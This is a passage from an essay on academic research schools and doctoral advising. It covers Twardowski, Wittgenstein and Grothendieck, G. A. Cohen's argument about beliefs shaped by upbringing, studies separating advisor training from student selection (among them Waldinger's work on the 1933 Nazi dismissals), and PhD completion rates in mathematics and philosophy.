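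Beginners entered an introductory seminar that sometimes had nearly 100 participants. They had to summarize classic texts faithfully and as clearly as possible, and Twardowski corrected every summary himself. Those who did well, attended regularly and wrote a good preliminary paper could join the main seminar. It sometimes got through only half a page of a text in a session, according to Kleszcz (2024) in *Kazimierz Twardowski on Teaching Philosophy and Philosophical Education*. Each member had a key to a reading room with individual desks, open from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. Twardowski spent eight or nine hours a day on the seminar. He also founded a philosophical society, and the school had two journals.

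He was far stricter than Hilbert and wouldn't tolerate even a slightly late paper. When students pleaded for a student he had expelled for breaking the rules, he reportedly replied that the student had either failed to understand the rules, and so lacked the intellect for philosophy, or had broken them deliberately, and so lacked the character.

Twardowski wanted his students to consider philosophical questions independently, which meant expressing their views clearly and justifying them. He didn't require them to agree with him. Brożek and colleagues say that Brentano could not bear to have his students challenge his ideas, whereas Twardowski welcomed criticism if it was clear and well reasoned. His students Jan Łukasiewicz and Stanisław Leśniewski went on to lead a famous school of mathematical logic in Warsaw, although Twardowski didn't work in that subject himself.

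*PhD students of Twardowski*, a list of 44 of his doctoral students, shows both the freedom and its limits. The theses include a psychological analysis of ambition, a study of utilitarianism and an inquiry into whether physical pain is an emotion. However, eight of the titles contain the word "judgment", a central topic for Brentano. A shared method can also exclude subjects. In his later years, Twardowski left metaphysics out of his teaching, apart from its history, because he no longer thought the subject could be studied scientifically.

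Even so, Twardowski had considerable authority. Łukasiewicz recalled that everyone at the student philosophy club waited to hear what Twardowski would say and believed he could solve any problem. Most of the people who have described the school admire it, and students who found the discipline unbearable were presumably less likely to write memoirs.

### Wittgenstein at Cambridge

Ludwig Wittgenstein taught at Cambridge for most of the years from 1930 to 1947. He had devoted students but published almost nothing in that time. People elsewhere relied on notes he had dictated and his students had passed around, so they had little to criticise. He also urged some of his best students to leave philosophy, including Francis Skinner, a gifted mathematician who became a mechanic.

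Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher who knew Wittgenstein well, remembered that people at Cambridge meetings jeered when he mentioned any philosopher other than Wittgenstein. Georg Henrik von Wright, a Finnish student who succeeded Wittgenstein as professor, thought it nearly impossible to learn from him without adopting his catchwords and even his gestures. He reported that Wittgenstein thought his own teaching harmed his disciples' independence, and von Wright feared he was right.

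Von Wright himself was an exception, as was Elizabeth Anscombe, and both came to Wittgenstein with standards from another source. Von Wright had already trained in Helsinki under the philosopher Eino Kaila. He founded the modern logic of obligation and permission, a subject that owed little to Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Anscombe, who did influential work on intention and ethics, had first studied at Oxford and was a committed Catholic.

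### Do great philosophers come in chains?

Brentano taught Twardowski, who taught Leśniewski, who taught Alfred Tarski, one of the greatest logicians of the 20th century. The sociologist Randall Collins argued in *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998) that such chains are normal. He mapped the links among roughly 2,700 philosophers in Asia and Europe over more than two thousand years, and classed each philosopher as major, secondary or minor by how much space later histories gave them. The major philosophers tended to have more links to other eminent philosophers, as teachers, pupils or rivals.

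Collins thought that pupils of eminent philosophers learn early which arguments matter and where there is room for new work, and also pick up some of their teacher's energy. He also thought that people in a field can follow only about three to six rival positions at once. A pupil who merely repeats the teacher therefore stays minor, which gives ambitious pupils a reason to rebel.

Fame skews who appears in such a map. Historians look up the teachers of famous people and read the work of famous teachers' pupils. Pupils also make their teachers famous. Anscombe and Rush Rhees edited Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* and published it in 1953, two years after he died. Izydora Dąmbska, one of Twardowski's students, was the first to edit and publish his manuscripts. A philosopher with equally good ideas but no pupils might have left papers that nobody read.

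Collins could accept most of this, because he defined greatness by influence on later generations, which nobody can have alone. On that definition, his chains show how reputations form, but they are poor evidence that teachers pass on research judgment. A complete list of a teacher's students is more informative because it includes the failures. Philosophers outside Poland would not recognize most of the 44 names on Twardowski's list.

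### How schools narrow, and what happens when the founder goes

A successful school can make other good work look pointless. René Thom, a Fields medallist at Grothendieck's institute, found his colleague's technical superiority crushing. Grothendieck's seminar drew the mathematicians of Paris, and Thom said this was why he left strictly mathematical work for more general ideas about biological form. Miles Reid, a British algebraic geometer, later complained that a generation of mainly French students had come to believe a problem was worth studying only if they could state it in very abstract terms. The students had copied Grothendieck's abstraction without his reason for it, which was to solve particular problems.

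Schools can also divide people into insiders and outsiders. As student numbers grew at Göttingen, some students had dinner with professors and swam with their assistants, while a growing number never met either. Courant believed that the resentment this caused helped the Nazis win over students before the dismissals of 1933 destroyed the school.

Grothendieck left the institute in 1970 and turned to ecological campaigning. Cartier (2015), in *Alexander Grothendieck*, warns readers not to confuse the man with gossip that he deliberately destroyed his own school. His departure did leave work unfinished. Illusie regrets that Grothendieck never gave a planned seminar on one important class of objects, whose theory remained scattered across many publications. But his students had learned enough to continue, and in 1974 one of them, Pierre Deligne, proved the last of Weil's conjectures without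 using the general theory Grothendieck had hoped to use.

Twardowski's school survived much worse. The Soviet invasion of 1939 ended philosophy in Lwów for decades, and five of his 44 listed doctoral students died between 1940 and 1944. But other students already held chairs in Warsaw, Poznań and Wilno. After the war, the communist authorities twice removed Dąmbska from her university, and she taught private seminars for the rest of her life. A school with several centres is harder to destroy, and students who move away also have to defend its habits to people who don't share them.

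### When everyone in the room agrees

A group of experts can all accept a false claim because it seems natural to people with their training. This happened in Grothendieck's seminar with a rule about traces. The trace of a square table of numbers is the sum of the entries on its main diagonal. If the table has a block of zeros in the lower left corner, its trace is the sum of the traces of the two smaller square tables along its diagonal. For example, the table with rows (2, 5) and (0, 3) has trace 2 + 3 = 5. Grothendieck explained at the board that a similar rule held for "triangles", which connect three much more complicated objects. The claim was false, but nobody objected.

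He then asked Daniel Ferrand to write up a related construction. Ferrand got stuck, went back to the simpler rule about traces, found that he couldn't prove it, and built a counterexample. He found the error because he had to write everything down; nobody had caught it by listening. The rule depended on details of how the three objects fit together, which the seminar had been ignoring. Deligne repaired the theory by keeping track of those details, and Illusie later found a more general repair.

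A philosophical school seldom gets such a decisive correction. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who grew up in a communist family in Montreal, explored the consequences in a lecture called *Paradoxes of Conviction*. In 1961 he could have done graduate work at Harvard or Oxford. He had no view about which had the better philosophers, and chose Oxford because moving to Europe sounded more exciting than moving to Massachusetts.

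At Oxford, Cohen learned to ask whether a statement was analytic or synthetic. An analytic statement, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true just because of what its words mean. The truth of a synthetic one, such as "all bachelors are tetchy", depends on something more. In his second year, Cohen read a famous article by Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, who denied that anyone could sort truths in this way. Cohen worked hard on Quine's arguments and decided they were bad. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly agreed with Quine, and he couldn't believe this was a coincidence.

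Cohen compares this to identical twins whom somebody separates at birth. One grows up a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet, each realises that she would have had her sister's religion if they had changed places. He set out the problem in three premises:

1. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than a rival when you know that you lack good reason to prefer it.
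2. You lack good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival.
3. Many people can see that they hold a belief rather than its rival because of their upbringing, and not because they have better grounds.

It follows that those people's beliefs are irrational. Cohen wasn't sure the argument was sound, but he found it hard to say where it failed. He didn't mean that every belief people learn from their teachers is suspect. Someone who learned at school that the earth is round can justifiably say that the evidence for this is overwhelming, whatever they would have believed had they grown up among flat-earthers.

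Cohen may have had especially good grounds for the Oxford view if each community knows a deeper case for its own view than outsiders do. But he answered that Harvard students presumably knew an equally deep case against it. Giving up religious and political convictions and keeping only less emotive, more theoretical beliefs wouldn't solve the problem either, because a belief about the analytic–synthetic distinction is already of that kind.

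The philosopher Brian Barry offered a more ordinary example. Two people see the same play and agree about its merits and faults, but reach different verdicts because they weigh them differently, and neither seems irrational. Cohen replied that each may think their own judgment is better, in which case the example is unlike Cohen's own. He thought it would be odd for them to go on disagreeing if they attributed the difference to background alone.

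Martijn Boot, in a reply also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, argues that Cohen's reasoning is fallacious. One reason to doubt it is that the cause of a belief is different from the reasons for it. Going to Oxford may explain why Cohen heard certain arguments, but those arguments may still be good. Cohen had partly anticipated this objection. He allowed that people may have thought carefully about their inherited beliefs, but he worried that people on the other side had thought just as carefully.

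A 2008 blog post, *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions*, argues that we need more detail before deciding. If the Harvard reasons are equally strong, and each side is simply more familiar with its own, the belief should lose its support at once. This seems right, so the second and third premises depend on whether Cohen could compare the two cases fairly. He had read Quine closely, which is more than many people do for the other side. But most of the articles he says helped him were by critics of Quine, and he didn't spend a year among people who could have answered those critics.

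Two of those critics, Paul Grice and Peter Strawson, defended the distinction partly by pointing out that philosophers largely agree about which statements are analytic. Pigden, in *Two Dogmatists*, objects that a community's ability to draw a distinction doesn't show that it marks a real difference. People could agree because they have learned a list of different kinds of statement that share a name. The objection applies to schools in general, since training alone can make people classify new examples the same way.

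Cohen relied only on his impression of his contemporaries, and students who already liked Quine may have chosen Harvard for that reason. His own case is better evidence than most, because he chose Oxford for a reason unrelated to the analytic-synthetic distinction. Philosophers still disagree about it. In the 2020 survey by Bourget and Chalmers, roughly three-fifths accepted or leaned towards the distinction and about a quarter rejected it.

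Made-up numbers show how much a loyal student's opinion should count. Suppose that 90% of Oxford students would accept the distinction if it were sound, and 85% would accept it even if it weren't. Hearing that one of them accepts it should then raise your confidence in it only from 50% to about 51%. Hearing that one rejects it should raise your confidence that it is unsound from 50% to 60%, because 15% would reject it if it were unsound and only 10% if it were sound. The more reliably a school produces agreement, the less you learn from each member who agrees, and the more attention its dissenters deserve.

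### Which students became independent?

Twardowski expelled people for breaking library rules and Hilbert barely supervised theses, yet both trained people who opened up new subjects. So strictness doesn't explain why students of some schools went their own way and students of others didn't. The amount of contact doesn't explain it either, because Wittgenstein's favourites saw a great deal of him.

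Having a second source of standards looks more important. Von Wright and Anscombe had one before they met Wittgenstein. Weyl found his at Göttingen. According to Bhāvanā's *Hermann Weyl in Göttingen (1904–1913)*, Ernst Zermelo convinced him there that set theory needed a rigorous basis, and Felix Klein's views influenced his early work. Twardowski told his students to learn one of the natural sciences, one of the humanities and some mathematics.

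What happened to people who disagreed also mattered. Weyl opposed Hilbert on the foundations of mathematics and still inherited his chair, and Raynaud replaced Grothendieck's topic with his own. Brentano's students became independent too, and one of them, Edmund Husserl, founded phenomenology. But if Brentano was as intolerant as Brożek and colleagues say, students who became independent risked losing their teacher, and more timid students may have decided to agree with him.

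Four schools are too few to prove any of this, and most of the stories about them come from their most successful members. Who counts as successful also depends on when you judge. Bégueri-Poitou gave up her thesis with Grothendieck, so anyone counting his students around 1970 would have listed her as a failure. Years later she wrote a different thesis, which answered another of his questions.

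## Do good advisors make good researchers or only attract them?

Great teachers tend to have gifted students, and it is hard to tell how much of the students' ability came from the teaching. A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that arises because better students choose, or are chosen by, certain advisors. It can make advisors look excellent even if their students learned nothing from them.

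Suppose that 10 of the 100 students entering a department will become leading mathematicians whoever advises them. A famous advisor chooses 10 students and judges talent well enough that 5 of them belong to that group. Half of the famous advisor's students will become leading mathematicians, compared with 5 of the other 90, or about 6%. The department's records would show a success rate nine times higher for the famous advisor's students, entirely because of how the advisor chose them.

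Students also choose their advisors. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates and found that most had been quite selective about their academic mentor, and that many had worked under another laureate. They had generally done so before either student or mentor won the prize, according to *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*. A student who can spot an outstanding scientist that early may already have good research judgment.

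A family tree full of famous names is therefore weak evidence of good advising. Famous ancestors are also easy to find if you go back far enough. In late 2007, the Mathematics Genealogy Project, an online record of who advised whom, listed 114,666 mathematicians, and chains of advisors and students connected 79% of them in a single network. If an advisor trains three students, each of them trains three more, and so on, the eighth generation has 6,561 members. This is one reason not to be too impressed by Moore's thousands of descendants.

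Advisors can help students' careers in ways other than training them. A letter from a well-known mathematician can get a student a job without improving their mathematics. The student will be grateful for either kind of help, but only training is relevant to whether advisors can pass on research judgment.

### Do prolific advisors train prolific advisors?

Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, used the Mathematics Genealogy Project to study fecundity, the number of doctoral students a researcher trains over a career. They focused on 7,259 mathematicians who earned their doctorates between 1900 and 1960, because earlier records are sparse and records for later graduates were still incomplete, as some mathematicians advise students for 50 years or more.

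They first looked for a formula that would describe how many students mathematicians have. They assumed that there are two kinds of mathematician, whom they called "haves" and "have-nots". A "have" spends a whole career in a position to train students, while a "have-not" may leave academia early. After each student, a mathematician either takes on another, with a fixed probability, or stops for good. The chance that a mathematician trains exactly k students is then

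> p(k) = π(1 − e^(−1/κ₁))e^(−k/κ₁) + (1 − π)(1 − e^(−1/κ₂))e^(−k/κ₂)

Here π is the share of "haves", and κ₁ and κ₂ set the scale for the two groups. Malmgren and colleagues estimated κ₁ at about 9.8 and κ₂ at about 0.47. The formula is a mixture of two discrete exponential distributions, so each term shrinks by a constant factor each time k increases by one.

For "haves" that factor is e^(−1/9.8), or about 0.90, which is also the probability of taking on another student. The remaining 10% or so never train anyone. For "have-nots" it is e^(−1/0.47), or about 0.12, so about 88% of them never train anyone. Malmgren and colleagues call 9.8 and 0.47 the average numbers of students, but the formula gives averages of about 9.3 and 0.14. Anyone with two or more students is more likely to be a "have" than a "have-not". About one "have" in 160 would train at least 50 students, as Moore did.

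The two scales stayed fairly stable for 60 years, but the share of "haves" rose and fell with the world wars and university funding. So whether a mathematician trained students depended a lot on the academic job market at the time.

The formula describes mathematicians in general, so it can't show whether students take after their advisors. To test that, Malmgren and colleagues compared the real family tree with randomly rewired ones. Suppose two people graduated in 1958 under different advisors. The computer could swap them, so that each counted as the other advisor's student. Every mathematician kept the same graduation date and number of students, and every advisor's students still graduated in the same years. After many swaps, any resemblance between advisors and their students should be due to chance. The researchers made 1,000 trees this way. They made another 1,000 in which students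 could only move between advisors who had graduated in the same year, and these led to the same conclusions.

They then sorted advisors by how many students they had trained, and divided the students into thirds by how long after their advisor they had graduated. Three groups stood out:

- Students of advisors who trained only one or two people went on to train 37% more students than the rewired trees predicted, whenever in the advisor's career they graduated.
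- The early students of advisors who trained ten or more people trained 29% more than predicted.
- The late students of those same prolific advisors trained 31% fewer than predicted.

If the prediction were three students each, the early students of a prolific advisor would average nearly four and the late ones about two.

The first result is surprising if you expect prolific advisors to produce prolific advisors. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that advisors with few students may know better how much effort each one needs, or may select or attract students with more aptitude for mentoring. In the second case, the advisors needn't have taught them anything about mentoring. The result could also come from how the data was collected. Mathematicians report their own details to the database, so some advisors with one recorded student may be in it only because that student became prominent. Rewiring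 the recorded links can't correct for people who are missing.

The decline among prolific advisors' students has similar rival explanations, all of which would produce the same pattern in a family tree. The advisor may have had less time for each student over time. Students who hoped to train many people themselves may have chosen rising mathematicians, while less ambitious students chose established ones. Or the advisor's field may have been crowded by the time the last students arrived, so fewer of them found jobs where they could train anyone.

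Fecundity, the number of students an advisor trains, is also a poor measure of research quality. It is related to success, since members of the United States' National Academy of Sciences in the sample had trained 14 students on average, compared with 3.1 for everyone else. But a brilliant mathematician at a college without a doctoral programme will have a fecundity of zero, while a mediocre one in a large department may have a fecundity of 20. Even Riemann never formed a school. Malmgren and colleagues showed that the number of students people train is related to their advisor's record, but not that good judgment passes from one generation to the next.

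In newer data, too, students with young advisors do no worse. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026) covers 250,838 pairs of advisors and students at 312 American universities, with doctorates from 2006 to 2019 in the sciences, engineering, medicine and the social sciences. Students of early-career advisors published more than students of late-career advisors, their papers were cited more, and they had 27.5% higher odds of getting a faculty job in the United States within five years. The gap in jobs was smaller in mathematics and computing, and it was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for students' publications during the doctorate.

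Older advisors had other advantages. In mathematics and computing, their students had 24% higher odds of later working with one of the advisor's collaborators without the advisor. Students of late-career advisors in general also scored slightly higher for "disruptive" research, meaning papers that later authors tend to cite without citing the earlier work those papers cite. But this difference disappeared when Hong and colleagues accounted for how disruptive the advisor's own papers were. These are associations, and students who seek out a young advisor probably differ from those who seek out a famous one.

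### Advisors who later won prizes

To separate training from selection, you would ideally assign equally talented students to advisors at random. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to approximate this by finding advisors who would have looked equally attractive to a student. The study covered 37,157 advisors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published nearly 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017.

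Ma and colleagues matched each advisor who later won a scientific prize with others who had not won one but had similar careers up to that point. They used 11 characteristics, including field, gender, university rank, publications, citations and number of students, and matched the ones that change over time year by year. They counted the prizewinners' students only if they had graduated before the prize. If students of equal talent go to advisors with equal reputations, the two groups of students should have been about equally good. The future prizewinners would differ from the other advisors mainly in a skill that nobody had yet recognised, the ability to do prizewinning research.

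In the raw data, students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely as other students to win a prize themselves and 4.4 times as likely to enter the National Academy of Sciences. Restricting the comparison to students who had graduated at least ten years before the advisor's prize made little difference. When Ma and colleagues compared students within the matched groups and adjusted for other factors, such as the student's own citations and coauthors, the ratios fell to 2.1 for prizes and 1.4 for the Academy. So most of the raw difference had other explanations, but a sizeable difference remained. The adjusted figures may be too low, because a good advisor might raise a student's citations, and the adjustment removes that part of the benefit.

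The two sets of students got their first jobs at universities of almost the same rank, which suggests that hiring committees thought them equally promising. Roberta Sinatra, a data scientist in Copenhagen who wasn't involved in the study, told Chemistry World that the controls impressed her and that the results made sense if mentors pass hidden know-how to their protégés.

The weak point is that Ma and colleagues couldn't match advisors on hidden skill, which didn't show in their records but which a perceptive student might have noticed in a seminar. Zuckerman's laureates seem to have done something like that. If the students with the best judgment recognised the best advisors before the prize committees did, they would have done better later even if they had learned nothing from them. For about ten years after graduation, students of future prizewinners did worse than the others, with 28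 citations a year compared with 37, before overtaking them. Perhaps their advisors had taught them to take on problems that are slow to produce results, but patient students may also have picked patient advisors.

Patronage is another possible explanation. An advisor's own membership of the National Academy roughly doubled a student's odds of election, in the same analysis where the effect of a future prize was 1.4. Existing members elect the new ones, so a member's students have their advisor among the voters, though they may also be better scientists.

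Ma and colleagues' other main finding was that students did best when they studied different topics from their advisor's and wrote only a small share of their papers with the advisor. They explain this by tacit knowledge, such as how to select problems and frame questions, which students can apply to new topics. Brian Uzzi, a coauthor, told Kellogg Insight that it is up to the student to break new ground with that knowledge. Advisors may judge success differently. In a 1981 study that Ma and colleagues cite, 62 highly productive mentors were asked about their most successful protégés and overwhelmingly named those whose careers were almost identical to their own.

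Independence may be a result of success as well as a cause. Someone who leaves research soon after the doctorate will have written most of their papers with the advisor, on the advisor's topics, while someone who keeps publishing for 30 years will almost inevitably have moved away from both. The figures on joint papers also mean less in mathematics, where advisors seldom put their names on students' work. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure tacit knowledge, and they call for research that does.

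Having more than one advisor may help a student find an independent direction. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) traced the careers of over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and neighbouring parts of physics and chemistry. They found that people with several advisors later trained more students than people with one. Students whose advisors came from very different specialities were more likely to train many people, but also more likely to train nobody. This fits the stories of von Wright and Anscombe, who had standards of their own before they met Wittgenstein, though it also suggests that such stories leave out people for whom combining different influences didn't work. This study also measures success by fecundity, so it shares that measure's faults.

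### When the Nazis dismissed the professors

The best causal evidence comes from the Nazi dismissal of professors. On 7 April 1933, the government passed a law that removed Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger used the dismissals to measure what happens to doctoral students when a department suddenly loses good mathematicians for reasons unrelated to the students.

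By the end of 1934 the German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, or about 18%. The professors who left were younger than their colleagues, and their papers had earned 47% of the citations. The losses were uneven. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors, and when the Nazi education minister asked Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics was doing there, he replied that there was "really none any more". Berlin lost 5 of its 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

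Waldinger had data on all 690 students who received a German doctorate in mathematics between 1923 and 1938 and whose department's quality he could measure. About 24% published their dissertation in a top journal, and 19% eventually became full professors. At the ten best departments, 25% of students became full professors, compared with 12% elsewhere. Selection biases this comparison, because German students often changed universities and the strongest tended to move to places like Göttingen for the doctorate.

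He therefore compared each department with itself before and after the dismissals. Suppose that the share of students publishing in top journals fell from 40% to 25% in a department that lost its best professors, and from 20% to 16% in one that lost nobody. Comparing the changes removes any lasting difference between departments, such as Göttingen's students, who may always have been better than Rostock's. The second department's 4-point fall shows what was happening everywhere, so the dismissals would account for the other 11 points of the first department's 15-point fall.

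Waldinger did this for all the departments at once. He measured a department's quality by the average citations its professors received for papers published between 1925 and 1932. A professor with two papers in those eight years, one cited 10 times and the other 6, scored (10 + 6)/8, or 2. His equation for each student's outcome included the department's quality, the number of students per professor, and whether the student was a woman or a foreigner. It also included a separate constant for each department, to account for its permanent advantages, and one for each year, to account for changes that affected the whole country. He then used only the part of the change in quality that the dismissals had caused.

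A rise of one standard deviation in faculty quality increased a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10. It also raised the student's lifetime citations by 6.3, compared with an average of 11. These are very large effects for people who had already got as far as a doctorate in mathematics.

Losing professors also left more students per remaining professor, so overcrowding alone might have harmed the students. Waldinger could separate the effect of overcrowding from that of faculty quality because some departments lost professors with few citations. Aachen, for example, lost three of its seven professors, and the average quality of its faculty rose. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), he ruled out overcrowding as the whole explanation.

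### What the design assumes

Waldinger's method works only if students in the damaged departments would otherwise have followed the same trend as students elsewhere. He reports several checks showing that the trends were similar before 1933, but later events could still have broken the pattern. For instance, if the regime had interfered more with departments that had employed many Jewish mathematicians, the students there might have suffered for that reason too. *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, a summary of a later paper of his, reports that the dismissals had little relation to how many ardent Nazis a department contained, which makes this somewhat less of a concern.

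A second worry is that the student body may have changed. If promising students avoided Göttingen after 1933, its graduates would have got worse even if the remaining teachers were just as good. Most of the students in the study had enrolled before the dismissals, but they could still have left, since the average doctoral student in Germany changed university once. Persecution also drove out Jewish students, though Waldinger found that excluding Jewish students from the analysis didn't affect his results.

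The study measures the effect of departments more than that of individual advisors. If a department has three professors who score 1, 2 and 9, its average is 4. Dismissing the third lowers the average to 1.5 for every student, including those whose own advisor stayed. Besides advisors, the students lost lectures, seminars and perhaps talented classmates. Waldinger told Times Higher Education that the dismissals did most harm to students whose own advisors were highly cited, so the advisor probably accounted for a good part of the loss, though we can't tell how much from the department averages.

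The results also don't show what good professors gave their students. Publishing in a top journal is reasonable evidence that a thesis was good. Getting a professorship depends more on who recommends you, and an advisor who had emigrated could do little for a candidate in Germany. Waldinger's measure of quality also covers only research, not teaching. Students at the best departments may have learned mostly from watching people do mathematics, as Courant thought he had from Hilbert's bad lectures.

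Waldinger concluded that countries today should concentrate doctoral training in a few large programmes at the best universities. That goes beyond his data. He shows that students do worse when good professors leave, but a country that sent all its students to three departments would also have only three sets of taste, and the history of research schools gives some reason to worry about that.

### Professors didn't need their colleagues

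Waldinger's companion study, *Peer effects in science* (2012), looked at the professors who stayed. It found no effect of local colleagues, even outstanding ones, on the output of physicists, chemists or mathematicians. Those who remained at Göttingen and Berlin had lost brilliant colleagues, but they published no less after 1933 than those at universities that lost nobody.

In a working version, *Peer Effects in Science* (2008), Waldinger also found no measurable effect from losing colleagues with the same speciality in the same department. But an average physicist who lost an average coauthor became 12.5% less productive, and an average chemist 16.5%. He couldn't test this for mathematicians because they wrote too few joint papers.

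The abstract of another version of *Peer Effects in Science* attributes the contrast with students to young researchers not yet having a professional network outside their university. An established mathematician who was stuck could write to a colleague in Zurich, while a student had to ask someone in their own department.

The result for professors also makes the one for students more believable. If the damaged departments had only become miserable places to work, with frightened staff and political meetings, the professors' research would probably have suffered too. It apparently didn't, so the students must have lost something that mattered to beginners in particular. This argument isn't conclusive, because a professor with a secure post and a half-finished research programme could probably keep working through conditions that would stop a student.

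In an interview for Clarivate's *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*, Waldinger described a 2016 study comparing the dismissals with Allied bombing. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings, and departments that had lost people were still doing substantially worse 50 years later. One reason was that the quality of the people they hired fell sharply. Waldinger suggested that good people may no longer have wanted to go there, or that the departments could no longer identify them, though he has no direct evidence for either. If the second explanation is right, the ability to recognise good research left with the people who had it, and their successors couldn't learn it from published work.

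### Later studies and philosophy

Waldinger believed in 2010 that he was the first to measure the effect of university quality on doctoral students by using a change that came from outside the universities. Hong and colleagues have since studied more than 360 times as many students, and *The academic Great Gatsby Curve* uses data on 245,506 mentor-mentee pairs in 22 disciplines. A bigger sample makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if good students go to good advisors. Hong and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations.

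A better study would use a chance event that separates students from their advisors. Waldinger describes work by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, who found that when prolific life scientists died, their coauthors' output fell. The same approach could show what happens to students whose advisor dies or unexpectedly changes jobs halfway through the doctorate, although the distress of losing an advisor might itself delay a thesis.

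None of these results concerns philosophers. Hong and colleagues' sample includes no humanities, and the other studies cover mathematics and the natural sciences. It would be hard to repeat Waldinger's study with the philosophers dismissed in 1933. He chose the sciences partly because the Nazis tried to impose their ideology on all subjects and did much more damage to some, such as history and sociology. Philosophy was presumably closer to history than to algebra in this respect, so if theses got worse after 1933, the reason might be limits on what students could write rather than the loss of their advisors.

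Philosophers would also have trouble agreeing on what to measure. If a famous advisor's students get more citations and better jobs, they may have become better philosophers, or they may have learned to write the kind of work the advisor's friends like. To tell which, you would need readers from rival schools to judge the theses without knowing who had advised them, and enough theses to average out the readers' tastes.

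## How many doctoral students finish, and why do the others leave?

Studies of what advisors do for their students usually leave out the students who quit. All 690 mathematicians in Waldinger's study had earned a doctorate, and so had everyone in the much larger study by Hong and colleagues. In American mathematics, such studies could leave out nearly half of the people who start a doctorate.

### Completion, attrition and time to degree

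A programme's completion rate is the share of an entering group who earn the degree within a stated number of years, and its attrition is the share who leave without it. Time to degree is how long students take to earn the degree, among those who finish. All three measures depend on which students you count and how long you track them.

The National Research Council's *The Path to the Ph.D.* (1996) quotes a hypothetical example from William Bowen and Neil Rudenstine, who studied doctoral programmes at ten American universities. Of 100 students who start together, 50 have the doctorate after six years, 25 have left and 25 are still working on it. After ten years, 60 have finished, 32 have left and 8 are still working. The completion rate therefore depends on the cut-off. Counting everyone without a degree after six years as a dropout would put attrition at 50%, although only 25 students had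 left and ten of the others would finish within the next four years.

Time to degree can be even more misleading, because it leaves out students who never finish. Suppose that the first 50 students to finish took six years each and the next ten took nine, for an average of 6.5. If the department then helps the last eight finish in their twelfth year, its average rises to about 7.1, so it looks slower even though more of its students finished. It could look faster by dismissing its slow students.

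Some departments count doctoral students from the first day of graduate school, while others count only those who have passed their exams and become official candidates, which leaves out everyone who left earlier. Students who transfer and finish at another university often count as having left, and some people take years off and then come back.

The starting date matters a great deal when you compare mathematics with philosophy. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, surveys people as they earn their doctorates. The median times for those who graduated in 2024 come from NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, statistical profiles by sex* and NCSES's *Humanities research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex and major field*, which combines philosophy with religious studies:

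| Median years since | Mathematics | Philosophy and religious studies |
|---|---|---|
| starting the doctoral programme | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| starting graduate school | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| earning a bachelor's degree | 6.7 | 11.3 |

Philosophers take about a year longer than mathematicians to finish, counting from the start of the doctoral programme, but nearly four years longer counting from the start of graduate school. Much of the difference probably comes from earlier master's degrees. About 85% of new doctorate recipients in philosophy and religious studies had a master's, compared with 64% in mathematics, and they were less likely to have earned it at the university that gave them the doctorate.

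Published figures for single departments can be badly wrong. Villanova University's *A Study of PhD completion rates in the Mathematical Sciences* points out that one website listed a completion rate of 36% for Rutgers mathematics, when the true figure was probably around 80%. The same website listed over 60% of mathematics students at Colorado State as finishing within six years, but gave a median time of 6.7 years. These figures can't both be true of the same group, because if most entrants finish within six years, the median time for those who finish can't be longer than six years.

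Villanova calculated its own estimates by dividing the average number of doctorates a department awards each year by the average number of first-year students it funded a few years earlier. Harvard awarded 9.8 a year and had taken in 11, which gives 89%. The method works only if the intake is fairly steady. A department that takes 20 students a year and graduates ten has a rate of 50%. If it cuts its intake to 18, the rate appears to rise to 56% before any of the new students could have graduated. Villanova averaged over 14 years to reduce this problem, but the same calculation using only the latest figures would be distorted. According to NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), the number of new full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health fell by 9.9% in 2025.

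### How many finish

The Council of Graduate Schools, an American association of universities, ran the best-known study. *Ph.D. Completion and Attrition* (Sowell, 2008) covers about 12,000 students who started doctorates at 30 institutions between 1992 and 1995. After ten years, 57% had finished and 31% had left, so about 12% were still trying to finish. The completion rate was 51% in mathematics, 59% in physics and 49% in the humanities as a whole. The report gives no separate figure for philosophy.

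These students started more than 30 years ago. NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* shows that the median time from starting graduate school to a doctorate in mathematics or statistics fell from 7.2 years in 1994 to 6.1 in 2024, but this doesn't show whether more students finish.

Completion rates in mathematics also vary widely between departments. Villanova's estimates for doctorates awarded from 1998 to 2011 are 80% for MIT, 78% for Berkeley, 41% for the University of Texas at Austin and 10% for the University of Toledo.

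The best figures for philosophy come from *Doctoral Program Attrition* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, for which Martin Willard and Carolyn Dicey Jennings collected data that universities had published. Of 97 students who entered programmes at a group of public research universities in 2006, 56% had finished ten years later, 8% were still enrolled and 36% had left. At the University of California's eight philosophy programmes, 49% of the students who entered between 2006 and 2009 finished within eight years and 62% within ten.

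Some well-known departments did better. Princeton lost 23% of its philosophy students, New York University 20%, Yale 17% and Michigan 11%. But the groups are small. Michigan lost 7 of 61 students and Yale 8 of 46, which is too small a difference to choose a university by.

### Leaving early and leaving late

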